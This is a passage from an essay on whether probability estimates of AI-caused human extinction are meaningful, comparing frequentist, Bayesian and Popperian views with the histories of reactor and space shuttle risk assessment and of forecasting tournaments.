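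Trust in the 20% estimate therefore has to rest on success on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is highly accurate on elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They say the forecaster's record wouldn't change their beliefs about aliens. That seems slightly too strict, since a good record is some evidence that a person doesn't make wild claims. But it can't count for much because, as the Cosmos Institute's April 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong* explains, forecasters become well calibrated on questions with short deadlines, a history of similar events and chances to correct course. An essay on Metaculus similarly treats wars, famines and pandemics as relatively predictable because they recur, and unprecedented events as the hardest to predict.

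Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, doubts that we can learn anything about the future from a forecaster's good calibration, even on ordinary questions. In his public letter *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, he discusses Alexander's predictions for 2019. Alexander gave 37 of them an 80% chance, and 31 came true. Masrani sees this as a fact about Alexander's feelings of confidence, which Alexander could have learned from a pub quiz book without waiting a year. Calibration is a property of the forecaster, as Masrani says. But a forecaster who is both well calibrated and often confident must know something about the subject, and a geography quiz wouldn't test whether someone understands politics.

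That suggests testing people on AI itself. Hickman proposes tracking who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of forecasting AI milestones, provided the questions mean what they appear to mean. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. A good record on such questions would be evidence that someone understands how fast AI is improving, but much weaker evidence that they can judge whether people will keep control of it.

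### Does ignorance mean 50%?

Alexander is wrong to say that someone with zero knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50%. Such a person would have to give 50% to destruction by 2050 and also 50% to destruction by 2100, which implies that there is no risk between those years. They could also divide the future into extinction, permanent AI rule, and everything else, and then the chance of extinction would seem to be one in three. Alexander doesn't think anyone is this ignorant, because everyone knows that most technologies don't destroy the world.

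This problem doesn't arise for the mystery coin because someone assigned its labels arbitrarily. "Heads" is as likely to be one side as the other, so the 50% comes from the labelling and not from ignorance about the process. Nobody assigned the labels "everyone dies" and "everyone doesn't die" that way. One participant in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a published dialogue about statistics, objects more generally that spreading belief evenly works tolerably well with only a few possibilities, but with a great many, any way of spreading it contains assumptions that nobody intended.

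Uncertainty about the future doesn't set a minimum probability for extinction either. People who distrust every specific story about AI doom sometimes still give doom a 1% or 5% chance, because the future is uncertain and smaller disasters do happen. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects that a precedent for one disaster doesn't guarantee even a 1% chance of another that is orders of magnitude worse. This removes an argument for a minimum, but it doesn't establish that the risk is below 1%.

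Alexander's broader defence still holds, because he bases his estimate on things people do know. He says that most technologies have not threatened human extinction, but that AI is probably more dangerous than a minor invention such as a new nutcracker. It is hard to judge how much more dangerous, and the answer depends on what AI resembles.

### A problem for every camp

Suppose a doctor wants to estimate the chance that a 50-year-old patient will live to 80. The patient smokes, runs marathons and has long-lived parents. The chance is different for smokers, marathon runners and people with long-lived parents, and very few people on record belong to all three groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they have traditionally raised it as an objection to frequentism, which defines probabilities as ratios within a class.

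The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that "the reference class problem is your problem too", whatever theory of probability someone holds. Cosmos Institute applies this to extinction by AI, which could be a case of a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability. Bayesians who don't count frequencies still have to decide which past events are relevant when choosing a prior. People who rely on track records have to decide which earlier questions resemble this one, as the case of the election forecaster shows.

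A Bayesian can avoid the problem by saying that a probability only expresses a personal degree of belief and needs no reference class. Any coherent number is then acceptable, including 95% and 50%. Cosmos Institute objects that a claim can't be wrong about the world if it doesn't have to correspond to anything in it. Most Bayesians would reply that they do want their beliefs to fit the world, and that evidence will bring estimates based on different priors closer together over time.

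*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* accepts the Bayesian framework but disputes this last step. New observations bear directly on asteroid risk, so people with different priors converge. With AI, each year without a catastrophe fits an optimistic theory about as well as a pessimistic one. The essay concludes that even a thousand years of safe AI would not remove the influence of the priors.

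This is true of some theories but not all. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at a constant 10% per decade and another puts it at 0.1%. One safe decade would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. A hundred safe decades would settle the matter for practical purposes, because their probability is about 90% on the second view and less than 0.003% on the first. The essay's argument works better against someone who expects no danger until AI reaches a certain level of ability. Nothing that happens before then counts against that view, and once AI reaches that level, the evidence may come too late to use.

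### Masrani and Chugg reject both sides

Frequentists are not the only critics of probabilities of doom. Masrani also criticizes them, though he works on Bayesian methods professionally and writes "I ain't no frequentist!" He and his podcast co-host, Ben Chugg, follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose bold ideas and try to refute them. Masrani distinguishes probabilities that rest on measurements or simulations, which he accepts, from those that rest on neither.

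Masrani criticises a passage in which the philosopher Toby Ord starts from the expert community's view that there is roughly a one in two chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within the coming century. Masrani imagines replying that he is also an expert and that his estimate is 0.00001%. He says neither person would find anything to criticise in the other's number, so nobody would learn anything from the exchange.

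The parody is a bit unfair, since Ord was reporting a community's view as well as his own. Alexander compares such figures to the statement that climatologists believe in global warming, which directs readers to people who have arguments but isn't itself an argument. Masrani would presumably skip the figures and discuss the arguments, which seems like a better use of time on AI risk, where experts disagree so widely.

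Masrani also has to explain how people make decisions without probabilities. Alexander imagines a president who learns that a flying saucer is about to land and puts the military on alert, but not the country's banana plantations. Alexander takes this as proof that the president considers an attack more likely than a request for bananas. Masrani says the president thought of several options and dropped the ones that didn't survive criticism. He similarly tells a friend who can't decide whether to quit his job that weighing the two options matters less than finding others, such as going part-time.

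Masrani rejects P(doom), but by the same method he concludes that AI risk deserves time and money, because Yudkowsky, Alexander and others successfully criticised his initial decision to do nothing. He thinks some events can be forecast probabilistically, such as the return of Halley's comet, which people's future discoveries presumably won't affect. He excludes superintelligent AI from such forecasts because it depends on knowledge nobody has yet. In *Is P(doom) Meaningful?*, a 2024 debate with a Bayesian podcast host, he and Chugg defended the Popperian position, and their side argued that probability is a poor tool for a future this chaotic and unpredictable.

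One objection is that people can't avoid using degrees of belief in everyday life. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, Masrani's correspondent points out that how strongly he expects rain affects whether he packs an umbrella, so he might as well make that expectation as accurate as he can. Criticism also tends to leave more than one option. It can establish that governments should do something about AI, but whether they should spend $1 billion or $100 billion depends on how likely the danger is, and "fairly likely" is still a probability even without a number.

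### A range in place of a point

If a single figure implies too much knowledge, a forecaster could give a range instead. The theory of imprecise probabilities represents a person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions, so each event has a lower and an upper probability. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* reaches a similar conclusion using econometrics, where Charles Manski calls a quantity "partially identified" if the data can narrow it to a region but not to a point. Some AI researchers are also drawn to ranges. A comment on *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* recommends infra-Bayesianism, which uses sets of distributions for cases in which the truth may not be among the hypotheses anyone has considered.

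A range better reflects the evidence, but it is harder to act on. Suppose a government could eliminate the risk of AI extinction at a price worth paying only if the risk is above 5%, and its range runs from 0.1% to 30%. Paying is worthwhile at the top of the range but not at the bottom. If the government always plans for the worst case, whoever supplies the highest credible estimate determines its decision. If it waits until the whole range is above 5%, it may never act. It could use the midpoint, about 15%, but it would then be relying on a single number again.

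Ranges can also get wider as people learn. Evidence that triples the odds would widen the government's range to 0.3%–56%. Someone who claims complete ignorance and starts with a range of 0% to 100% will never learn anything this way, because tripling the odds at every point leaves the same range. To learn from the evidence, the person has to exclude some possibilities before looking at it, and that takes the same kind of judgment as choosing a prior.

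Narayanan and Kapoor notice another problem with asking people for one number when they have a range in mind. The usual scoring rules reward a forecaster for reporting the mean. Suppose someone's belief about the risk is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 10%. The median is about 0.3%, but the mean is about 1.4%, so an honest forecaster would report more than four times the median, which many people would call their "true belief".

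Some decisions don't require a precise probability. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* holds that even a 1% chance, within a decade, of technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify precautions and urgent research. People whose range of estimates is entirely above 1% can then agree that these steps are justified without settling on a number, but anyone whose range starts at 0.1% can still disagree.

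The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. But he reasons that if mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, that would save over eight million lives on average (0.1% of a world population of just over eight billion). This calculation doesn't require an estimate of the overall risk, because the result is the same whether the risk falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. It does require an estimate of how much the mathematicians would help, which is no easier to measure than the risk.

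### The argument in the autumn of 2026

Hubinger's ">10%" introduced the question to people who had never followed it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign." She quotes Narayanan and Kapoor and repeats their point that forecasts of rain and plane crashes are based on data and extinction forecasts aren't. She adds that combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. She also shortens Hubinger's deadline from the next decade to 2030, which would make his claim much more extreme. But she then dismisses the prediction partly by appealing to a rather loosely chosen reference class, religious forecasts of the end, which she says have always been wrong over thousands of years.

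Gold contrasts people who estimate the probability of human extinction from AI with epidemiologists during the Covid pandemic, who had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to work from. He says that claiming a probability implies having evidence, which Alexander had denied two years earlier. They may both be right, because Alexander describes what forecasters mean by such numbers and Gold describes how the public understands them.

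Other critics were less interested in whether the number was valid. Shendruk thinks talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as scams that use faked videos of politicians. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the warnings came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. He also asks what the number is a probability of. Risk analysts often multiply the chance of a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is, and he complains that "AI" is too vague to be the hazard.

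Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what people want the forecast for, a question the earlier debate mostly skipped. He argues that some forecasts are small talk, others are bids for attention or reputation, and even an accurate one may not help with a decision. He describes a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never considered that the demand might be for laptops and games consoles. He would rather discuss how things could go wrong with AI than swap percentages.

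He also describes a new project that tries to make forecasts of catastrophe easier to check. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves Tetlock, AI systems forecast AI-caused losses ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of 10% of the world's population. People will be able to compare the forecasts with some of the smaller losses. This record would be similar to the asteroid researchers' record of small impacts, although nobody yet has a theory connecting small AI accidents to large ones. The forecasts currently put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at under 5%.

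The most prominent exchange of the autumn was mostly about AI rather than probability. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to superintelligence. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that each generation of AI models has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level. In his reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker says that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. To show how high that is, he compares it with the odds a prediction market gives Marco Rubio of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison only makes sense if the two probabilities belong on the same scale, as Alexander has said all along.

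## What did the disputes over reactor and space shuttle safety show?

Reactor and spacecraft engineers had to estimate the chance of disasters that had never happened, decades before people began estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. They argued about the numbers and about whether such numbers meant anything. Unlike the people arguing about AI, they could eventually compare their estimates with actual accidents.

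### Adding up the ways a reactor can fail

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of the damage that the worst reactor accident could do. The AEC had no good way to estimate how likely that accident was. According to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), some experts refused to give a number because doing so would lend credence to the idea that anyone could come up with one. When the AEC updated the study in 1965, the consequences looked even worse, and officials hoped that a low probability would put them in perspective. A contractor offered a range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million billion per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe, on average, before a major accident. The AEC didn't publish the update.

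In 1970, a senator asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for an earlier study of reactor accidents, and the AEC promised a new study instead. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team of more than 50 people for three years. Their Reactor Safety Study, usually called by its document number, WASH-1400, came out in 1975. The team used what engineers now call probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of a system accident by combining the probabilities of the component failures that lead to it. Engineers can use this method to estimate the chance of a meltdown even if they have never seen one, as long as they have enough data on failures of components such as pumps and valves.

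The main tool is the fault tree, which starts from a failure and works back through its possible causes. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. A backup system should then flood the reactor's core with water. It fails if a valve sticks, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance, or if both of its pumps fail, each with a 1 in 100 chance. Causes that must occur together multiply, and alternative causes roughly add:

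Both pumps fail: 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.0001

Backup system fails: 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011

Core damage: 0.001 × 0.0011 ≈ 1 in 900,000 per year

The first line assumes that the pumps fail independently. If the same mechanic has serviced both badly, they will fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If one pump failure in ten is of this kind, the chance of losing both pumps rises about tenfold, and the chance of core damage nearly doubles. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives a more extreme example, the Fukushima plant in Japan, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion, but the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 at once.

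Rasmussen's team added up the probabilities of the accident paths they had identified and got about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The team calculated that this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year for the 100 reactors it expected the US to have by about 1980, in a passage reproduced in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016). Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC, instead told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice.

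### What the Lewis review objected to

Critics thought the comparison with poker conveyed far too much certainty. Anyone can calculate the odds of a poker hand exactly, but Rasmussen's team had to guess many of its inputs. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory duties, asked a panel of seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

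Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the fault-tree method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. They couldn't tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed that the margins of error were "greatly understated". The probabilities might be too low because the study handled common-cause failures badly and might have missed some ways for an accident to start, or too high because it didn't account for people's ability to improvise. In March 1975, for example, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, but the operators shut the reactors down safely.

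The panel also found the calculations almost impossible to follow, which had made them hard for outsiders to check. It most strongly criticized the executive summary, by far the most widely read part, for playing down both the uncertainty and the consequences of an accident.

Where data ran short, the panel allowed specialists to use "credible subjective probabilities", but it didn't want anyone to feel pressed to quantify what they couldn't. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, was more of a frequentist about the overall probability of a core melt. In a footnote, he doubted that the method could give high confidence that this probability was well below the upper limit set by operating experience. US reactors had then run for only a few hundred reactor-years without a core melt, so that limit was far above 1 in 20,000.

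In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimates of overall risk reliable. A senior official quoted in *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, remembered the decision as having "a chilling effect on the staff".

### Minus 0.88 core melts

Rasmussen defended his results before Congress that February using a Bayesian analysis. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, had treated WASH-1400 as an expert's opinion and combined it with the operating record. They adjusted the study's figure upwards to allow for its critics, and the adjusted figure had the same weight as an observation of one core melt in 6,667 reactor-years. The US record was 310 reactor-years without a core melt, and they counted the Browns Ferry fire as 0.03 of a core melt. The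 most likely core-melt rate was close to the original WASH-1400 figure, even though they had first assumed that this figure was probably ten times too low.

Easterling (1980), in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, worked out why. The prior that was supposed to represent those 310 reactor-years had the same effect on the most likely value as observing minus 0.88 core melts in 120 reactor-years:

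(1 − 0.88) ÷ (6,667 + 120) ≈ 1 in 57,000

A prior meant to be cautious had cancelled almost all of the critics' influence. The criticism is right about the most likely value, but the average of the same distribution is about 1 in 6,000, nearly twice the average in WASH-1400. Whether the Bayesian analysis supported Rasmussen therefore depended on whether he quoted the most likely value or the average.

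Another statistician, Martz (1979), objected on principle in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency*. Apostolakis and Mosleh had used the operating record for the prior and expert opinion for the likelihood, the term for how probable the evidence is at each possible failure rate. Martz wanted the opposite. Apostolakis and Mosleh answered that new evidence about rare events will almost always come from experts, and that Bayes' theorem can take evidence of any kind. They later added that the prior and the likelihood are both subjective, and that they considered coherence the only objectivity available. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two terms, so swapping their labels wouldn't change the result. The underlying disagreement was over how much an expert's opinion should count relative to the operating record, though everyone involved was willing to use Bayesian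 methods.

### How an accident revived the method

On 28 March 1979, about two months after the NRC's retreat, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open, cooling water drained away, and operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps they needed. Before WASH-1400, safety engineers worried mainly about large pipes bursting. The report concluded that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, and Three Mile Island involved both.

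The team hadn't foreseen the exact sequence of events, and Bartel points out that it had studied a different manufacturer's pressurised-water reactor. But the accident made the study look much better. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing it as important for licensing and setting research priorities. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using risk assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the data and methods allowed.

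The accident at Three Mile Island did little to confirm the estimated core-melt risk of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. *Science and Its Limits*, an essay written before Chernobyl, notes that light-water reactors, the type the study covered, had run for only about 700 reactor-years when the accident happened. If the estimate was right, the chance of a core melt by then was about 3.4%. Rasmussen conceded that he might be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and at 1 in 2,000 the chance would have been about 30%. The accident did support the study's list of weak points, and regulators went on using the method mainly to find more of them. Wellock thinks this worked better once nobody was trying to use the method to prove that reactors were safe.

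### Two accidents, three readings

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 gave people a second major accident to argue about. Islam and Lindgren asked in *Nature* how many reactor accidents there would be, and readers were still sending replies the following year. A. W. F. Edwards, a Cambridge statistician known for his book on likelihood, wrote twice. Robert Oliver and Tat Chi Chow also took part, and their later paper, *Predicting nuclear incidents* (Chow and Oliver, 1988), used a Bayesian analysis with a prior from WASH-1400.

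At that point, there had been two famous accidents in roughly 4,000 reactor-years. A frequentist would estimate a rate of 1 in 2,000, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 16,500 to 1 in 550. Someone who relies on likelihood alone would compare how well different rates predict the record, without saying how probable any of them is. A rate of 1 in 2,000 makes exactly two accidents about 16 times as probable as a rate of 1 in 20,000 does. A Bayesian can give a probability for each rate, but only after choosing a prior.

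The table applies these approaches to the two accidents. The calculations are illustrative and don't come from the letters. The last column gives the chance of at least one more accident in the next 4,000 reactor-years, or about ten years for 400 reactors.

| Approach | Estimated rate | Chance of another accident |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 1 in 2,000 | 86% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1 in 1,333 | 88% |
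| Bayesian, prior equivalent to one accident in 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 8,000 | 37% |

The frequentist and the Bayesian with a uniform prior nearly agree. The two Bayesians are much further apart, because one gives weight to Rasmussen's engineering analysis and the other starts with no opinion about reactors. The disagreement behind the 86% and the 37% is about whether to trust WASH-1400, although someone who saw only those two figures might take it for a dispute between frequentists and Bayesians about probability.

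The next accident that everyone counts was Fukushima in 2011, about 10,500 reactor-years after Chernobyl. If the rate had been 1 in 2,000, a gap that long would have had only about a 0.5% chance. The Bayesian who trusted WASH-1400 would have given it a 34% chance. This seems to support the engineering analysis, but reactors may also have become safer after the first two accidents, and some people count a partial meltdown at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989, which would split the gap in two.

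### Testing the numbers after Fukushima

After Fukushima, several researchers compared the estimates with the same worldwide record but disagreed on how many accidents it contained. *The risk of a major nuclear accident* (Lévêque, 2013) includes early demonstration reactors that supplied power to the grid. Raju leaves out the experimental ones and keeps accidents in which a significant amount of fuel melted. Rose and Sweeting exclude more of the smaller accidents and count Fukushima's three ruined reactors as one event, since a single tsunami wrecked them. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a range that also depends on how one counts Fukushima.

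| Source | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lévêque | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| *Exploring the limits of safety analysis* | 3 to 5 | 10,000 to 15,000 | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5,000 |

Even frequentists have to decide what counts as an accident, and here that decision changes the rate by a factor of almost three. But every rate in the table is at least four times as high as Rasmussen's figure of 1 in 20,000. Rose and Sweeting's count is one of the most favourable to the industry, and even its 95% interval, from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548, excludes his figure.

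That comparison uses all the world's reactors as the reference class. Rasmussen's team studied two American reactors and wrote about American plants, not Soviet ones like Chernobyl, which had no containment building. Rose and Sweeting count 3,731 reactor-years in the US to the end of 2011, with one core melt at a commercial power reactor, Three Mile Island. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 17%, so the American record is compatible with the estimate. Robert Budnitz, who sat on the Lewis panel, said in 2015 that the study's frequencies were "more or less right". Whether one agrees depends largely on whether one counts Chernobyl and Fukushima as evidence about American reactors.

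Lévêque considers several explanations for the gap between the estimates and the world record, including bad luck. He suggests that experts could still point to an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, which allowed a 5% chance that the rate was above 1.3 in 10,000. He mistakenly converts that limit to one accident per 769 reactor-years, which would put the observed rate of 1 in 1,300 within the expected range. The limit is actually one per 7,700, so the observed rate is far outside that range.

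His better explanation is that risk assessors left things out. A fault tree covers only the failures that analysts think to include. Safety studies usually assumed that a plant would get outside power back within 24 hours, but Fukushima was without it for 11 days because the earthquake and tsunami had also devastated the surrounding region. The plant's designers had prepared for a wave of 3.1 metres, but the tsunami was over 10 metres high.

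### Raju's test

Raju tested estimates of accident rates that were much lower than Rasmussen's. Companies hoping to build reactors in India quoted core-damage rates of about 1 in 1.4 million reactor-years for Areva's design and 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's. Indian officials gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Raju started with a uniform prior over accident rates and updated it on the eight accidents. He found a probability of about 1 in 10³¹ that the true rate was as low as 1 in 10 million. Counting Fukushima as one accident raised that probability only to 4 in 10²⁴.

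He says he had to use Bayesian methods because a frequentist can't state the probability that the industry's figure is right. That's true, but a frequentist can still reject the figure, because if it were right, eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years would have a probability below 1 in 10²⁷. Frequentists and Bayesians have no reason to disagree when the evidence is this strong.

The industry could answer that its new designs are not comparable to the reactors that melted, or, in de Finetti's term, not exchangeable with them. Raju anticipated this and ran a second model in which reactors grow steadily safer as the industry gains experience. The industry's figures still had a probability of at most about 1 in 5 billion. But he assumed that safety had improved by no more than a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors. Reaching 1 in 10 million from the observed rate requires a factor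 of about 5,000, so his prior had nearly ruled out the industry's claim before he looked at any accidents. He tells readers they can choose a different limit.

Raju's result is therefore decisive against such figures for the existing fleet, but weaker against the claim that new reactors are thousands of times safer. However, the manufacturers' main evidence for that improvement is another probabilistic risk assessment. In his 2014 talk *Beware of the Assumptions*, George Apostolakis, by then an NRC commissioner, distinguished statistics based on accidents at whole plants from risk assessments that combine accident scenarios with data on components. A new reactor has component data from the start but takes years to build up an accident record of its own.

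### The space shuttle

According to Bartel, NASA took up fault trees in the 1960s, found that the resulting numbers had huge uncertainties, and was backing away from them just as the nuclear industry became interested. NASA had a specific reason to distrust such numbers. By later accounts, General Electric had calculated a less than 5% chance of landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home, and NASA's leadership stopped the work because publishing such numbers could greatly harm the programme. Six of the seven crews then sent to land on the moon did so, and all seven came home.

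In the early 1980s, NASA planned to use the space shuttle to launch probes powered by plutonium, so safety analysts needed to know how likely the shuttle was to explode on the way up. Its two solid-fuel boosters were an obvious worry. Robert Weatherwax and William Colglazier, risk analysts working for the US Air Force, found 32 failures in 1,902 launches of earlier solid rockets, or about 1 in 59. With two boosters on each shuttle, that rate suggests a failure on about 1 flight in 30. In 1983, they used this record in a Bayesian analysis and estimated the risk at about 1 in 35.

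NASA used 1 in 100,000. In a 1985 document, its officials argued that the earlier rockets had been unmanned, and that the probability of success for a vehicle carrying people was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They described this as a difference in philosophy between unmanned and manned programmes, "numerical probability usage" versus "engineering judgment". Engineers do take more care over a rocket that carries people, so a record of unmanned rockets may overstate the danger. But reducing the risk from 1 in 35 to 1 in 100,000 would take an enormous amount of extra care, and NASA had no data showing that it had achieved such a reduction.

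The shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its boosters, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers typically put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at management's rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA officials had argued that the probability of mission success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

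The 24 successful flights before Challenger couldn't support management's figure of 1 in 100,000 either. By the same calculation as for the 100 machines, 24 flights without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the chance of failure per flight, so the record was also compatible with 1 in 35 and 1 in 10.

The engineers who estimated 1 in 100 were also using judgment, and management's 1 in 100,000 was a numerical probability, so "engineering judgment" doesn't describe the difference between the two sides very well. NASA's management demanded a closely matching record from people who gave high estimates but accepted a very low estimate without any record. We would expect this double standard if people were choosing their methods to fit their conclusions.

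By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two of them in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, but less than one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

The estimate of 1 in 35 from the rocket record also looks good, but partly by luck. It covered only the boosters, and it implies about four booster disasters in 135 flights. The boosters destroyed only Challenger, but NASA then redesigned their joints, so nobody knows how many disasters there would have been otherwise. NASA lost Columbia in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch.

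NASA returned to probabilistic risk assessment after Challenger. Near the end of the shuttle programme, its analysts estimated that each of the first nine flights had carried about a 1 in 9 risk of disaster. If that estimate was right, even the engineers had been far too optimistic about those flights, and there was only about a 35% chance that all nine would avoid disaster.

### What AI risk writers made of the reactor case

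Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked on AI risk, cited Rasmussen's study as a success in an early draft of a paper on whether AI could rapidly improve itself. They wrote that the study came before any nuclear accidents and correctly predicted several details of the Three Mile Island accident that earlier experts had missed. Their source was a popular history of Bayesian statistics.

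Jonah Sinick, in *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, checked the claim as part of a project on whether people can know what to do about AI. He concluded that the case had little relevance because many people were already worried about reactors, the knowledge involved was highly specific to them, and the study made a huge number of small predictions rather than a few striking ones. The study mentioned tidal waves, but it ran to 21 volumes, and a reader in 2011 could probably have found a warning in them about almost anything. The passage was left out of the final paper, partly because nobody had had time to check it, according to a comment on Sinick's post.

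The draft was also wrong about the history. Fuel had melted at a French power reactor, Saint-Laurent, in 1969, and at several experimental reactors before that. Sinick also made a mistake when he wrote that only 500 reactor-years had passed before Three Mile Island. Commenters thought this was too low, and they were right if he meant the whole world, because Raju counted about 2,000 by 1980.

Sinick's reasons mostly hold up, but his point about small predictions doesn't apply to the study's best result, that small leaks and operator error mattered more than big pipe breaks. That conclusion was general, and it went against what safety engineers were concentrating on at the time. A fault tree for an AI system that produced a similar result would be useful even to someone who didn't believe its final probability. Some AI developers and regulators have started to use the technique.

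The reactor and shuttle disputes give some support to the hypothesis about method. The Lewis panel rejected the certainty of Rasmussen's number without knowing whether the number was too high or too low, so its members can't have been objecting to the conclusion. The AEC and NASA are better examples of the reverse, where people judge a method by whether they like its conclusions. The AEC became keen on probabilities when it hoped they would make alarming consequences look remote, and NASA's management set probabilities aside when they came out high.

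Nobody could have known in advance which method would work best in these cases. Past launches indicated the shuttle's risk much better than management's judgment did, but after Chernobyl the accident record alone made another disaster look more imminent than it was. Rasmussen's fault trees revealed neglected dangers but still seem to have understated the worldwide risk. People learned this from the accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years and 135 shuttle flights, and they still disagree about which reactor accidents to count. AI developers can also collect records of smaller failures, but nobody will be able to check an estimate of the probability of human extinction against several observed cases.

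## Should experts be weighted by how accurate they have been?

In 1979, Apostolakis and Mosleh used their own judgment to decide how much weight to give an expert's opinion about reactors. They could instead have asked the experts questions whose answers would soon be known, and given the most weight to whoever did best. Few organisations had tried this. The US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted experts' probabilities in 1976 and dropped them a few years later because nobody had validated them, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*.

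### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock ran the first large test of political forecasters. Over almost 20 years he questioned 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, including journalists, economists and intelligence analysts. He asked them, for example, whether apartheid would end peacefully and whether Quebec would leave Canada. They usually answered by dividing ten points among three possible outcomes.

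*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) gives a total of about 29,000 predictions, while the blog post *the dismal performance* (2010) gives 82,361. Counting each answer as one prediction instead of three removes most of the difference.

Tetlock published the results in a 2005 book, and his best-known summary was that the average expert was about as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, warns against concluding that expertise is worthless, because non-experts did even worse. But the results weaken the case for relying on credentials, because on questions with a usable base rate, experts did worse than simple rules that needed no expertise, such as predicting that whatever had usually happened would happen again.

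### The intelligence tournaments

The US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, then paid for a contest to find out who could do better. From 2011 to 2015, five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year Tetlock and Mellers picked the most accurate 2% of the volunteers, called them superforecasters and had them work together.

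According to Tetlock, the project's combined forecasts beat the control group's by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, disputes the common claim that superforecasters also beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by about 30%. The 30% compares the project's best method of combining forecasts with a thinly traded prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. When the project's volunteers used a market too, they did about as well as the analysts, which is still impressive for amateurs without classified information. Much of the 30% therefore came from how the project combined its forecasts.

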